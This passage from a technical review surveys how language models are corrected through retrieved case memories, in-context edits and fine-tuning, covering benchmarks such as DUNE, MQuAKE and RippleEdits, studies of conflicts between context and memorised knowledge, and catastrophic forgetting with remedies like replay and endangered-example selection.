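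Every question within a key's radius gets the same replacement answer. This works for rewordings, but not for a related question like "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?", which needs a different answer. Hartvigsen and colleagues acknowledge that GRACE edits each behaviour in isolation. If a correction changes the model's answer about the latest pandemic in the US from swine flu to COVID, its answer about the second-to-last pandemic doesn't change.

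### Corrections that the check misses

A check can also err by rejecting corrections that apply. In *DUNE*, Akyürek, Pan and colleagues (2023) wrote 951 corrections as ordinary sentences and tested them with about 10,000 questions. About 4,000 of these resembled questions the corrections applied to, but had answers that should not change. For example, a correction stating that 13 plus 62 is 75 should affect a question about the total in two baskets of 13 and 62 apples, but not one about how many apples weigh 100 pounds.

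They compared a SERAC-style check with retrieval that always supplies a correction. Instead of a counterfactual model, the language model itself received the correction in its prompt. GPT-4 gave these results on questions about news from 2022:

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No corrections | 61.4 |
| SERAC-style check | 59.6 |
| Always the nearest correction by embedding | 33.3 |
| Always the nearest correction by shared words (BM25) | 95.4 |
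| The right correction, supplied directly | 98.1 |

With the classifier's check, accuracy was about the same as without corrections, probably because the classifier let few of the right corrections through. Akyürek and colleagues suspect the cause was its training data, which covered events from 2021. GPT-4 did much worse with retrieval by embedding than with no memory, presumably because the retrieval often supplied the wrong news item and GPT-4 was prompted to answer from it.

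Retrieval by shared words (BM25) did best, but it generally lowered accuracy on questions whose answers should not have changed. It also did little for arithmetic word problems, on which Llama-2-7B scored 43.0% without corrections, 42.9% with BM25 and 59.9% with the check. A classifier trained on one sort of correction may therefore fail on another. A maintainer who adds a check needs to test it both on in-scope questions and on questions whose answers should not change.

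Newer models still apply corrections too widely. In *TASK Memory*, Zhao and Wu (2026) tested five open models with 8 to 27 billion weights. They put a correct note in the prompt, then asked about the same relation for a different subject, as in the Canadian question. They counted only questions that the model answered correctly without the note. With the note, the model wrongly gave the note's answer 5.3–24.3% of the time, compared with less than 1% without it.

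Their remedy gives each note its own threshold. The program compares the model's internal representation of the question with a stored representation of the note's subject. If the match is below that threshold, the program withholds the note and adds a vector to the model's activations that steers the model toward its own answer. With Qwen3-8B, this reduced wrong uses of notes on neighbouring questions from 39.2% to 7.5%. (The 39.2% is above the range just given, so it evidently comes from a different measurement.) With 3,000 notes in memory, the system scored 0.926 and BM25 retrieval scored 0.731.

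Zhao and Wu also tried steering the model toward its notes without checking whether the notes applied. This lowered a combined score, which measures both using notes and leaving other answers alone, from 0.811 to 0.780.

### Consequences that take several steps

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model also changes answers that follow from a correction combined with other facts. If the British prime minister changes from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" must change too, although the correction doesn't mention a spouse. Each question chains together two to four facts. In one example, one correction changes WALL-E's creator from Andrew Stanton to James Watt, and another moves the headquarters of Watt's employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. The model should then answer Beijing instead of Emeryville when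 asked where the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters.

Editing the weights worked badly on these questions. After edits by a method called MEMIT, GPT-J recalled 96.2% of the changed facts when asked directly, but it answered only 7.0% of the chained questions correctly. Before the edits, it had answered 40.5% of the original versions correctly.

Zhong and colleagues' alternative, MeLLo, stores the changed facts in a memory and works through a question in steps:

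1. The language model writes the first sub-question and answers it from its weights.
2. The retriever finds the stored fact closest to the sub-question.
3. The model checks whether that fact contradicts its answer, and changes the answer if it does.
4. The model uses the result to write the next sub-question, or gives the final answer.

The contradiction check does a similar job to SERAC's classifier, but it runs at every step. SERAC uses only one correction per question, so it could not supply both changes in the WALL-E example.

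With GPT-3.5, MeLLo correctly answered 52.1% of the questions about invented changes when the memory held only the changes for the question being asked, and 30.9% when it held the changes for 3,000 questions. On real changes between 2021 and 2023, accuracy fell less, from 91.1% to 85.5%. Each of those questions involved only one change, while a question about invented changes could involve up to four, and the retriever has to find them all. The scoring was lenient, because a question counted as correct if the model got any of its three wordings right.

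Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark called RippleEdits that separates six types of test. One of their edits gives the musician Prince an invented sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

| Test | Example | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Nicholas's siblings | now include Prince |
| Composition with a fact about the new sibling | the professions of Prince's siblings | now include Nicholas's |
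| Composition from another subject | the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | now include Nicholas |
| Alias | the siblings of Prince Rogers Nelson | now include Nicholas |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson as Prince's sibling | stays |
| Other relations | Prince's mother | stays |

The best method left the weights alone and put the changed fact in the prompt. With GPT-3, it averaged 82.8%, 90.3% and 77.7% on three sets of edits, but only 33.3%, 69.0% and 31.0% on logical generalisation. In a sample of 100 of these questions, GPT-3 declined to answer 49. Cohen and colleagues supplied the right fact directly, so a system that has to retrieve the fact from memory could do worse.

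Later work has not resolved this problem. *ChainEdit* (2025) still describes logical generalisation as the most challenging type of consequence, and *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) tests for it with questions generated from logical rules. Zhao and Wu gained 7.5 points on MQuAKE by combining text notes with small, removable changes to the weights, which suggests that notes alone still miss some chained answers.

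Zhong and colleagues corrected a widely used subset of MQuAKE in 2024 because some of its edits conflicted, so older scores on that subset may not be comparable with newer ones. *HyperPatch* (2026) uses a corrected version and scores the individual steps as well as the final answer. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) scores the changed step, the unchanged step and the whole question separately, which helps to locate a failure.

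CBR-KBQA avoids part of this problem because its facts are in a database. Once someone updates the UK's prime minister there, a query that looks up the prime minister and then that person's spouse returns the new prime minister's spouse. Facts that follow logically from a correction may still have to be added separately. For example, adding Nicholas to Prince's siblings doesn't add Prince to Nicholas's unless the database applies a rule that siblings are mutual.

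A case does affect multi-step questions in a different way, because its scope includes every longer question whose answer depends on its relation. The Marshall question, for example, depended on the relation in the Worcester case.

### Why an unchanged average can mislead

Even when researchers test questions outside the scope, they often report only average accuracy, which can stay the same while many individual answers change. Suppose that a system answers 70 of 100 out-of-scope questions correctly and that a maintainer then adds a case:

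| | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 62 | 8 |
| Wrong before | 8 | 22 |

Accuracy is 70% before and after, but the case has fixed eight answers and broken eight others. If two of the 22 answers that stayed wrong also changed, from one wrong answer to another, drawdown is 18%. For n questions, each with one right answer:

change in accuracy = (fixed − broken) / n

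drawdown = (fixed + broken + changed but still wrong) / n

CBR-KBQA's score stayed at 69.4% after the education cases were restored. It could therefore be that no answers changed, or that dozens were fixed and dozens broken. Drawdown would distinguish these possibilities, but it counts the eight fixed answers as damage along with the eight broken ones. A maintainer needs separate counts because users may already rely on the answers that broke. To get them for a single added case, the maintainer can run the retriever on the test questions, select those that now retrieve the case, and compare their answers before and after it was added.

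## When the right case is retrieved and the model does not follow it

A new case has no effect if the model still writes the same query after reading it. According to premise 4, the model follows the right case once the retriever has returned it.

Mitchell and colleagues tested something close to this with retrieve-and-prompt, the version of SERAC that gives the retrieved correction to the base model, T5-large, rather than to the smaller model trained to use corrections.

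| Model that reads the correction | Edit success, ordinary questions | Edit success, hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| T5-large, no training with corrections | 0.487 | 0.278 |
| T5-small, trained to use corrections | 0.986 | 0.913 |

This comparison isolates the last step, because only the reader differs. The better reader did better because it had been trained with corrections. Size doesn't explain the gap, since it had less than a tenth as many weights as T5-large. T5-large had learned to answer questions from its weights alone, so it had not been trained to use extra text in its input. The result shows that a model may lack the skill of using a correction, but not how often a model that has learned to follow prompts will fail.

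### Ignoring, copying and blending

For a given question, let a_w be the model's answer from its weights alone and a_c the answer that the retrieved material supports. The two conflict when a_w ≠ a_c. A point fix nearly always creates a conflict, because the maintainer adds the case to change the model's answer.

The conflict can go wrong in several ways. Suppose that the retriever has found the Worcester case for the question about Marshall's school:

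| Failure | What the new query asks for | What the database returns |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the case | the school's mascot | the mascot |
| Copying it where it doesn't fit | the Worcester Warriors' colours | the wrong colours |
| Blending it with the old answer | something that is both the school's mascot and its colour | nothing |

*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) calls the first two context-ignoring and context-overfitting. Their remedies conflict, because anything that makes a model follow its cases more closely also makes it more likely to copy a case that doesn't apply.

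### From ignoring to over-copying

The standard way to study such conflicts comes from Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. They took passages that a model had used to answer correctly and replaced the answer with another name. In one passage, the United States declares war on Taiwan in 1917 instead of Germany. If the model still answers "Germany", the answer must come from its weights. With p_o as the share of original answers and p_s as the share of substituted ones, they defined

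memorization ratio = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

A T5 model trained on the Natural Questions benchmark gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and one trained on news questions did so up to 75% of the time. On questions that resembled the training data, the ratio rose from under 15% for a model with 60 million weights to at least 50% for one with 11 billion.

Many answers matched neither source. In one passage, the substitution replaced "the crazy chicken" with "Chile" as the meaning of "El Pollo Loco", and the model answered "the oiled bird".

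Training also affects whether a model uses what it retrieves. Longpre and colleagues found that T5 relied more on memorised answers when the passages in its training had been less relevant. If the passages seldom contain the answer, the model learns to answer without using them. CBR-KBQA was trained with better retrieval, but its penalty term discouraged use of the cases.

Later studies seemed to disagree. *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge* (2024) describes one in which models relied almost entirely on the passages when a good retriever supplied several. In another, models tended not to rely on the substituted passages, perhaps because these were incoherent. But models tended to keep their original answer when the input contained evidence on both sides. The neighbours of a corrected question can easily be mixed this way, with one new colour case among several old mascot cases.

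By 2023 the more visible problem was over-copying. In *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023) corrected models by stating a new fact in the prompt. They also tried adding 32 demonstrations of three kinds. In "copy" demonstrations, the question matches the new fact exactly; in "update" demonstrations, it rewords the fact; and in "retain" demonstrations, it concerns something else and keeps its old answer. The table gives the percentage of rewordings for which the model preferred the new answer and the percentage of neighbouring facts for which it still preferred the original one.

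| Prompt | GPT-J, rewordings | GPT-J, neighbours | OPT-175B, rewordings | OPT-175B, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new fact | 15.9 | 83.2 | 14.3 | 86.9 |
| New fact alone | 91.0 | 37.9 | 94.1 | 32.3 |
| New fact and 32 demonstrations | 95.2 | 77.0 | 98.8 | 85.1 |

When given the fact alone, both models followed it readily but also applied it to neighbouring facts, and the larger model was no better at avoiding this. With the demonstrations, OPT-175B left neighbouring facts almost unchanged.

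### How often recent models follow a contradicting sentence

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models 450 factual questions, such as who directed a certain film, and supplied a sentence containing a wrong answer to each. In one condition, the model saw only the sentence and the question. In another, it had already given its own answer in the conversation. A further test, on 100 of the questions, added an instruction to use its own knowledge and a warning that the document might contain errors. The figures are the percentages of questions on which the model gave the wrong answer from the sentence. "Obscure" subjects are the third with the fewest Wikipedia page views, and "famous" subjects are the third with the most.

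| Model | Sentence alone, obscure | Sentence alone, famous | After own answer, obscure | After own answer, famous | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |

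When told to answer only from the document, all five followed the document every time. So premise 4 holds well when the model sees a single clear sentence before answering. It holds less well when the model has already answered, especially on famous subjects. This matters for systems that draft a query before retrieving.

The experiment measures how often models defer to false sentences. This makes the two sources easy to tell apart, but a maintainer wants the model to defer to true sentences. When the prompt reminded Llama of its earlier answer, it switched to the sentence's answer on 83.0% of the questions it had originally got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right. This is somewhat reassuring, because a maintainer mostly corrects wrong answers, and those may be the ones a model resists changing least. But the other four models showed no reliable difference between the two groups of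 questions.

Popularity is only a rough proxy for how firmly an answer is fixed in a model. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports a better predictor of resistance. Jeripity Venkata identifies it as how changeable the fact is, and says changeable facts are harder to override. If so, the facts that need correcting most often are also harder to correct. In the 450 questions, which mostly concern stable facts, the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry did not predict resistance once popularity was taken into account.

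### Plausibility, wording and position

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) varied the plausibility of passages that contradicted a model's own answer. For example, if the model's answer is that boulders from an asteroid impact made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible contradiction is that the gravity of Mars made them, and an implausible one is that a dance party did. They told GPT-5.2 to ignore the passage and answer multiple-choice questions from its own knowledge. It scored 89.2% when the passage matched its own answer, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible.

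When instead told to use only the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower on implausible passages than on agreeing ones. Most true corrections are plausible, so this weakness should seldom affect them. But a database can have correct relation names that look wrong, and a model may change such a name to one that looks right when it copies a case.

Sun and colleagues also compared adding an explanation of the contradiction with repeating the passage. Repetition helped at least as much when the model was supposed to use the passage, and did less damage when the model was supposed to ignore it. This suggests that in a case memory, several cases with the same relation may work better than one case with a long comment. The restored education cases did include several with the same relation.

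Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 open models with prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. Larger models tended to keep the memorised capital more often. The form of the question also had a large effect. Replacing a plain question with a sentence to complete that began "Of course, the capital of" shifted Qwen3-14B's rate of memorised answers by 95 percentage points.

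The distance between the correction and the question also mattered, but its effect was inconsistent. Adding about 128 tokens of unrelated prose between them raised the rate at which the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model followed the false statement from 29% to 93%. The same amount of prose lowered the rate by up to 28 points in Qwen3 models and 39 points in Ministral-3 models. When the added text instead listed the true capitals of other countries, Pythia models of almost every size followed the false statement less often as the list grew. A prompt with twenty retrieved cases resembles such a list, since most of the cases are correct, similar in form and about something else.

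Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that the balance between memory and context is not a stable property of a model. A maintainer therefore can't rely on a published rate and has to test the prompt and model actually in use.

### When the model reasons first

A model that reasons before it answers may not follow a correction that arrives after the reasoning. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, Li, Shi and Li (2026) had three open models reason from one version of a passage, then gave them another version with a different answer. When the models continued from their stored reasoning, they followed the new version only 9.5–24.0% of the time. When the same reasoning went into a new request, with the new version placed last, they followed it 40.7–78.0% of the time.

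Most of that difference came from the order of the inputs in two of the three models. Telling the model to verify its earlier reasoning didn't solve the problem, whereas having it reason afresh led it to follow the current passage in most conflicts. An agent that retrieves a case halfway through a task should therefore start its reasoning again. (Corrections made in the weights have a related problem: *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's own reasoning often led it back to the outdated fact.)

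A model's written reasoning is also a poor guide to why it ignored a case. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, compared what eight models wrote when they accepted a false document and when they rejected it. Reasoning for opposite answers to the same question was almost as similar (0.784) as reasoning for the same answer (0.817), while reasoning about unrelated questions had a similarity of 0.140. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same facts about the comet hunter Tsutomu Seki before half accepting that he was a politician and before denying it. The models' confidence ratings were slightly informative, but not enough to diagnose an individual failure.

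Combining a correction with other knowledge is harder than repeating the correction, and blending occurs during this step. Yamin and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking a premise about cause and effect and asked a yes-or-no question that required a further step. For example, if heavy rain makes deserts expand, does it promote the growth of cacti? Accuracy was 90% or more when the premise agreed with the models' existing knowledge, 60–75% when it added something new, and close to the 50% expected from guessing when it contradicted that knowledge. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 160 examples raised accuracy on new premises to about 90% but hardly helped with contradictory ones. A model might reasonably reject some of these premises, so the test is harder than following a sensible correction would be.

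*MemoReason* (2026) reports a similar result. When researchers replaced real names in reasoning problems with invented ones, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and other models fell until about half the names were invented, then partly recovered as more were replaced. The models therefore did worse with a mix of real and invented names than with invented names alone.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) traced part of this failure to planning. When they gave Llama-3.1-8B changed facts, it often abandoned a sound chain of steps to try to resolve the contradiction. Their method, DecKER, has the model plan with blanks in place of names, as in "the author of *Three Sisters* is [blank]; the spouse of [blank] is…". DecKER then fills each blank from the memory of corrections if one applies, and from the model if not. With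 this method, accuracy fell only slightly when the facts changed.

A database query already has this form. The variables in SPARQL are the blanks, and the database fills them, so a surprising fact can't disrupt the plan. The case and the model's weights can still conflict over the plan itself, meaning which relations to use and how to join them. None of these experiments measured that kind of conflict. A model may have no learned preference among the relation names in a private database, in which case its weights are unlikely to override the case. But CBR-KBQA's reuse module had trained on thousands of queries over one database and could have strong biases toward particular plans.

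### The dilemma of deference

A model that follows every retrieved case will also follow the wrong ones. A model that weighs each case against its own belief will resist some of the right ones. Which is worse depends on how often each source is right. Among the questions where they conflict, let p be the share for which the case leads to the right answer and m the share for which the weights do. (For the rest, both are wrong.) If the model follows a fraction f of the right cases, and a fraction g of the cases that contradict a right answer in its weights, then

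accuracy = f p + (1 − g) m

A model that always follows its cases has f = g = 1 and scores p. Weighing the sources does better only if

(1 − g) m > (1 − f) p

Suppose a model resists half of the misleading cases but also resists 5% of the good ones. If p is 0.90 and m is 0.08, it scores 0.895, slightly less than the 0.90 it would get by always following the retrieved case. If p is 0.60 and m is 0.35, it scores 0.745 instead of 0.60.

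A high p favours deference, but a carefully kept memory does not guarantee one, because p depends on whether the case is right for this question. A case about colours can be free of errors and still be the wrong one to copy for a question about mascots. With twenty neighbours in the input, cases that don't fit will be far more common than cases with errors. The model therefore needs to judge whether a case applies, and its confidence in its own answer is a poor substitute for that judgment.

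### Ways out

The most direct remedy is to train the reuse module to rely on its cases. Longpre and colleagues added passages with substituted answers to T5's training, and the memorization ratio on questions from the training set fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. Accuracy on unaltered news questions, which the model hadn't trained on, rose from 21.4% to 25.8%, but accuracy on the training questions fell from 70.9% to 64.9%. CASPER's training applies the same idea to cases by scrambling their labels.

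Such training can also make a reader follow cases that don't apply. SERAC's reader was trained only on corrections that applied, so it depends on the classifier to filter out the rest. Training a reader to work without the classifier would require examples in which the right response is to ignore the case, like the retain demonstrations. These examples are easily lost. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a retriever rewarded only for successful edits stopped choosing retain demonstrations altogether. The paper's alternative also rewards leaving unrelated answers unchanged, and its retriever continues to choose a mixture of demonstrations.

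Another approach is to train models to reason over the corrections they are given. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) does this and reports over 80% accuracy on corrections written as free text. Rewarding only correct answers does not seem to be enough to make models reason faithfully from what they retrieve. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) scored how faithfully search agents trained with that reward used retrieved information in their reasoning, and the best agent reached only 0.586 out of 1 on multi-step questions. The paper proposes rewarding faithfulness as well.

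Without further training, a developer can mark a case's source and authority, for example by stating in the prompt that a maintainer has checked it and that it overrides what the model learned in training. The closest evidence comes from Jeripity Venkata's experiment, where the model followed the same sentence every time or as little as 6% of the time, depending on which source the prompt instructed it to favour. That instruction covered the whole document, whereas Pasupat and colleagues' tag marked a single case. The tag helped when the case fitted and hurt when it didn't. Marking a case as authoritative also gives it more influence if it is mistaken or malicious, so it matters who can apply the mark.

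*FaithfulRAG* (2025) has the model write out its own version of the facts, compare each fact with the retrieved text, and only then answer. This makes the conflict explicit, but it may also make the model harder to correct, as happened with several models in Jeripity Venkata's experiment after they stated their own answer.

Running the query provides a check that a memory of plain facts lacks. In the Marshall example, it would catch the blended query, which returns nothing, but miss the mascot and Worcester queries, which both return something. Simple text checks that the query contains the relation from the new case and the entity from the question would help with those. A program could also write one query with the new case and one without it, run both, and flag the question if the results differ. Someone must still decide which result is right, but during a point fix the maintainer already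 knows.

If a new question exactly matches a stored one, the program can skip the model and run the stored query, so the answer doesn't depend on whether the model follows the retrieved case. This would have prevented Cook and colleagues' agents from repeating their errors.

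## Correcting the weights instead: fine-tuning and catastrophic forgetting

Fine-tuning trains a correction into the model's weights, so the correction doesn't depend on the retriever finding a stored case or the model using it. But according to premise 5, changing the weights takes more resources than adding a case and makes other answers worse. These drawbacks are the main reason to keep a case memory.

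### How training on one answer changes another

A language model answers every question with the same weights. Fine-tuning uses a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases, and training moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction. Write θ for the weights, η for the step size and g_new for the gradient on a new example:

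θ′ = θ − η g_new

The same step also changes the loss on an old example, whose gradient is g_old:

change in old loss ≈ −η (g_old · g_new)

The inner product in brackets multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. When it is positive, the step also improves the old answer. Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018) call this transfer in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*. When it is negative, learning the new example partly undoes what the model learned from the old one, which they call interference.

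Suppose a model had only two weights and a maintainer trained it on the Worcester question with a step size of 0.1. The gradients here are invented.

| Question | Gradient | Inner product with (2, 1) | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| New: What are the Worcester Warriors' colours? | (2, 1) | 5 | −0.5 |
| What are Duke University's colours? | (1, 1) | 3 | −0.3 |
| Who is Rihanna's brother? | (1, −2) | 0 | 0 |
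| What is Duke University's mascot? | (−2, 1) | −3 | +0.3 |

The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability, so a rise of 0.3 multiplies that probability by about 0.74. If the model gave the right mascot query a probability of 0.90, one step would reduce it to 0.67. Four such steps would reduce it to about 0.27, and another query could become more probable. The gradients change after each step, so the formula is accurate only for small steps. Training on the Worcester question alone would not correct this, because the loss it minimises doesn't include the mascot question.

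One way to avoid interference is to allow only changes that leave old inputs alone. A layer of a network multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W. If training adds ΔW to the matrix, then

(W + ΔW) x = W x + ΔW x

and the output for x stays the same whenever ΔW x = 0. For an old input (3, 4), a row of changes (4, −3) adds 4 × 3 − 3 × 4 = 0, while for a new input (1, 0) it adds 4. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) restricts training to changes of this kind. Each distinct old input rules out a direction, however, and a model with enough varied old inputs has few directions left. The method therefore has a threshold that sets how much interference to tolerate.

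### From McCloskey and Cohen to Kirkpatrick

Researchers expected some forgetting from the start but thought it might be mild. Hinton and colleagues suggested in 1986 that the many small weight changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones, so the inner products in the formula would average out near zero. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) recounts the experiments that contradicted this. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, trained simple networks on one dataset and then another, and found drastic forgetting after even a little new training. McCloskey and Cohen called it catastrophic because it was much worse than human forgetting.

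The same kind of network can learn both sets of data if training alternates between them, so forgetting doesn't mean the network is too small. Research groups in the 1990s proposed rehearsing old data, now usually called replay, and making the network use sets of units that overlap less for different inputs. Two groups showed in 2013 that modern deep networks still forgot.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed another remedy in 2017, elastic weight consolidation, which makes it costly to change the weights that old answers depend on:

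L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ_i,old)²

Here F_i estimates how much the old answers depend on weight i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, moving a weight by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the loss if F_i is 100, but only 0.005 if F_i is 1. Das and colleagues cite McCloskey and Cohen's paper and Kirkpatrick's as evidence that fine-tuning causes forgetting, though Kirkpatrick's is mainly about preventing it.

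### Was the fine-tuning baseline strong?

When Das and colleagues fine-tuned their comparison model on new questions alone, its performance on old questions collapsed. It still lost 6.5 points on the old questions when they mixed in old examples. They report only one mixture of old and new examples, although mixing in old data is among the oldest remedies for forgetting and prevented it entirely in Pasupat and colleagues' experiments.

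It also matters which old examples go into the mixture. Malon, Li and Kruus (2022), in *Fast Few-shot Debugging for NLU Test Suites*, look for the ones in danger. Their problem is close to a maintainer's: they have ten examples of something a model gets wrong, and want to fix it without spoiling the rest. The method has these steps:

1. Fine-tune the model on the ten examples until it gets them all right.
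2. Search the original training data for 20 examples that the model used to get right and now gets wrong.
3. Go back to the original weights, and fine-tune on all 30 examples until the model gets them all right.

In terms of the formula, step 2 finds old examples whose inner products with the new ones are negative. Malon and colleagues tested this with BERT, a small language model from 2018, on tasks such as judging whether one sentence implies another. The table gives results for one set of errors, involving sentences with if-clauses.

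| Training | Accuracy on the error (%) | Accuracy on original test (%) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 83.8 | – |
| Ten new examples only | 100.0 | 81.3 | 11 seconds |
| Ten new and 20 endangered examples | 100.0 | 84.1 | 25 seconds |
| Full retraining, new examples mixed in | 46.8 | 83.5 | 3.5 hours |
| Full retraining, new examples repeated often | 92.0 | 83.6 | about 7 hours |

Choosing endangered examples preserved the original accuracy better than four other fast methods on 11 of 13 sets of errors. But on one set of errors in judging sentiment, original accuracy fell from 92.5% to 88.5%. The test sentences also came from templates, which makes their errors easier to correct through training than errors in real questions.

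Even training on the ten new examples alone lowered original accuracy by at most 3.4 points, far less than the collapse Das and colleagues saw. Malon and colleagues stopped as soon as the model had the ten examples right, which took at most three passes through them. Their model also only had to choose between a few labels, while Das and colleagues' model had to write whole queries, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But some of the collapse probably came from training for too long.

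#### Staying close to the original model

How much a model forgets also depends on which of several correct answers it learns to give. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared two ways of training a model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers that someone supplies. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Both methods reached similar scores on the new task, but the model's scores on unrelated benchmarks fell much more after supervised fine-tuning.

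Their explanation is that a task often has several right answers, and supervised fine-tuning may push the model toward one that it would hardly ever have given. They measured how far the model moved by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its output before and after training, on the new task only. A toy version of the problem asks whether a handwritten digit is even or odd, and accepts any digit of the right parity. Suppose the original model gives one image of an even digit these probabilities:

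| Model | "2" | "4" | "7" | Share on even digits | Divergence from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Trained, close to original | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Trained to answer "4" | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.20 |

These invented numbers illustrate how two models can be equally good at the task but differ greatly in how far they have moved from the original model. This divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the toy experiment and 71% with the language models.

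Reinforcement learning keeps a model close to its original behavior because it starts from answers the model already gives. When Shenfeld and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers closest to the original model's own, the model forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. So when several queries are correct, a maintainer fine-tuning a query-writing model should train it on the one it is most likely to write.

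Reinforcement learning would not have helped Das and colleagues' model much, because it can only strengthen answers that the model sometimes produces. A model that has never been given the name of a relation will almost never write it by chance.

#### Replaying what the model writes

Replay normally requires the original training data, which the makers of most language models don't publish. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, had the model generate a substitute. Given nothing but the marker that opens a document, a language model writes text resembling what it trained on. They then fine-tuned the model with two losses:

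L = L_new + λ L_replay

The replay loss penalises any change in the model's predictions on the text it generated earlier. When a 1-billion-weight Llama model was taught Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, ordinary fine-tuning lowered its scores on general-knowledge tests. Adding the replay loss prevented almost all of that drop.

The penalty works only if the model has spare capacity. Marek and colleagues trained two small models, one on 20 tokens per weight and the other on 17,000. The lightly trained model could improve its Spanish without losing English, but the heavily trained one could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other. Companies often train small models on very large amounts of text to make them cheap to run, so the models that are easiest for a maintainer to fine-tune may also have the least spare capacity for corrections.

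Low-rank adapters, usually called LoRA, limit how much training can change the weights. Training keeps the original weight matrix fixed and learns two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, this reduces the trainable numbers from 16.8 million to 131,072. An earlier study found that LoRA learns less and forgets less than full fine-tuning, but in one of Marek and colleagues' tests it learned less and forgot more. They used the same learning rate for every method, which may have been a poor choice for LoRA, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a small update is safe.

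Das and colleagues used a fine-tuning baseline that is weak by current standards. Training on the examples most at risk of being forgotten, or adding a replay penalty, would probably have prevented some of the 6.5-point loss. These methods might not have closed the gap on the new relation, where mixed training scored 13 points below the case memory.

### Twenty facts, one after another

Most of these remedies concern one round of training on one new task. A maintainer, however, makes corrections repeatedly, each time changing weights that already contain the earlier ones. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of repeated training by teaching twenty invented facts, one at a time, to Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights. One fact was that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. For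 each fact, they trained a new low-rank adapter and merged it into the weights before starting on the next.

The experiment compared two kinds of training data. Repeated statements gave the same sentence over and over in two formats. Varied examples gave 24 different texts per fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences of the fact in some situation, and contrasts with what people normally believe.

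The test questions asked the model to recall the fact, recognise it in other words, apply it, or combine it with other knowledge. For example, one asked whether a vessel made of Zorvathine would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Strict scoring accepts only the right conclusion, that it would melt. Lenient scoring also accepts an answer that states the fact but doesn't draw the conclusion. Right after training on repeated statements, the lenient score was 26 to 28 points above the strict one, so the model could often state the fact without being able to use it. With varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points.

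After the twentieth fact, the researchers tested the first nineteen again, with strict scoring:

| Training for every fact | Accuracy on the first 19 facts (%) |
|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 1 |
| Distillation, teacher writes the answers | 13 |
| Distillation, student writes the answers (forward divergence) | 27 |
| Distillation, student writes the answers (reverse divergence) | 31 |
| Varied examples | 46 |

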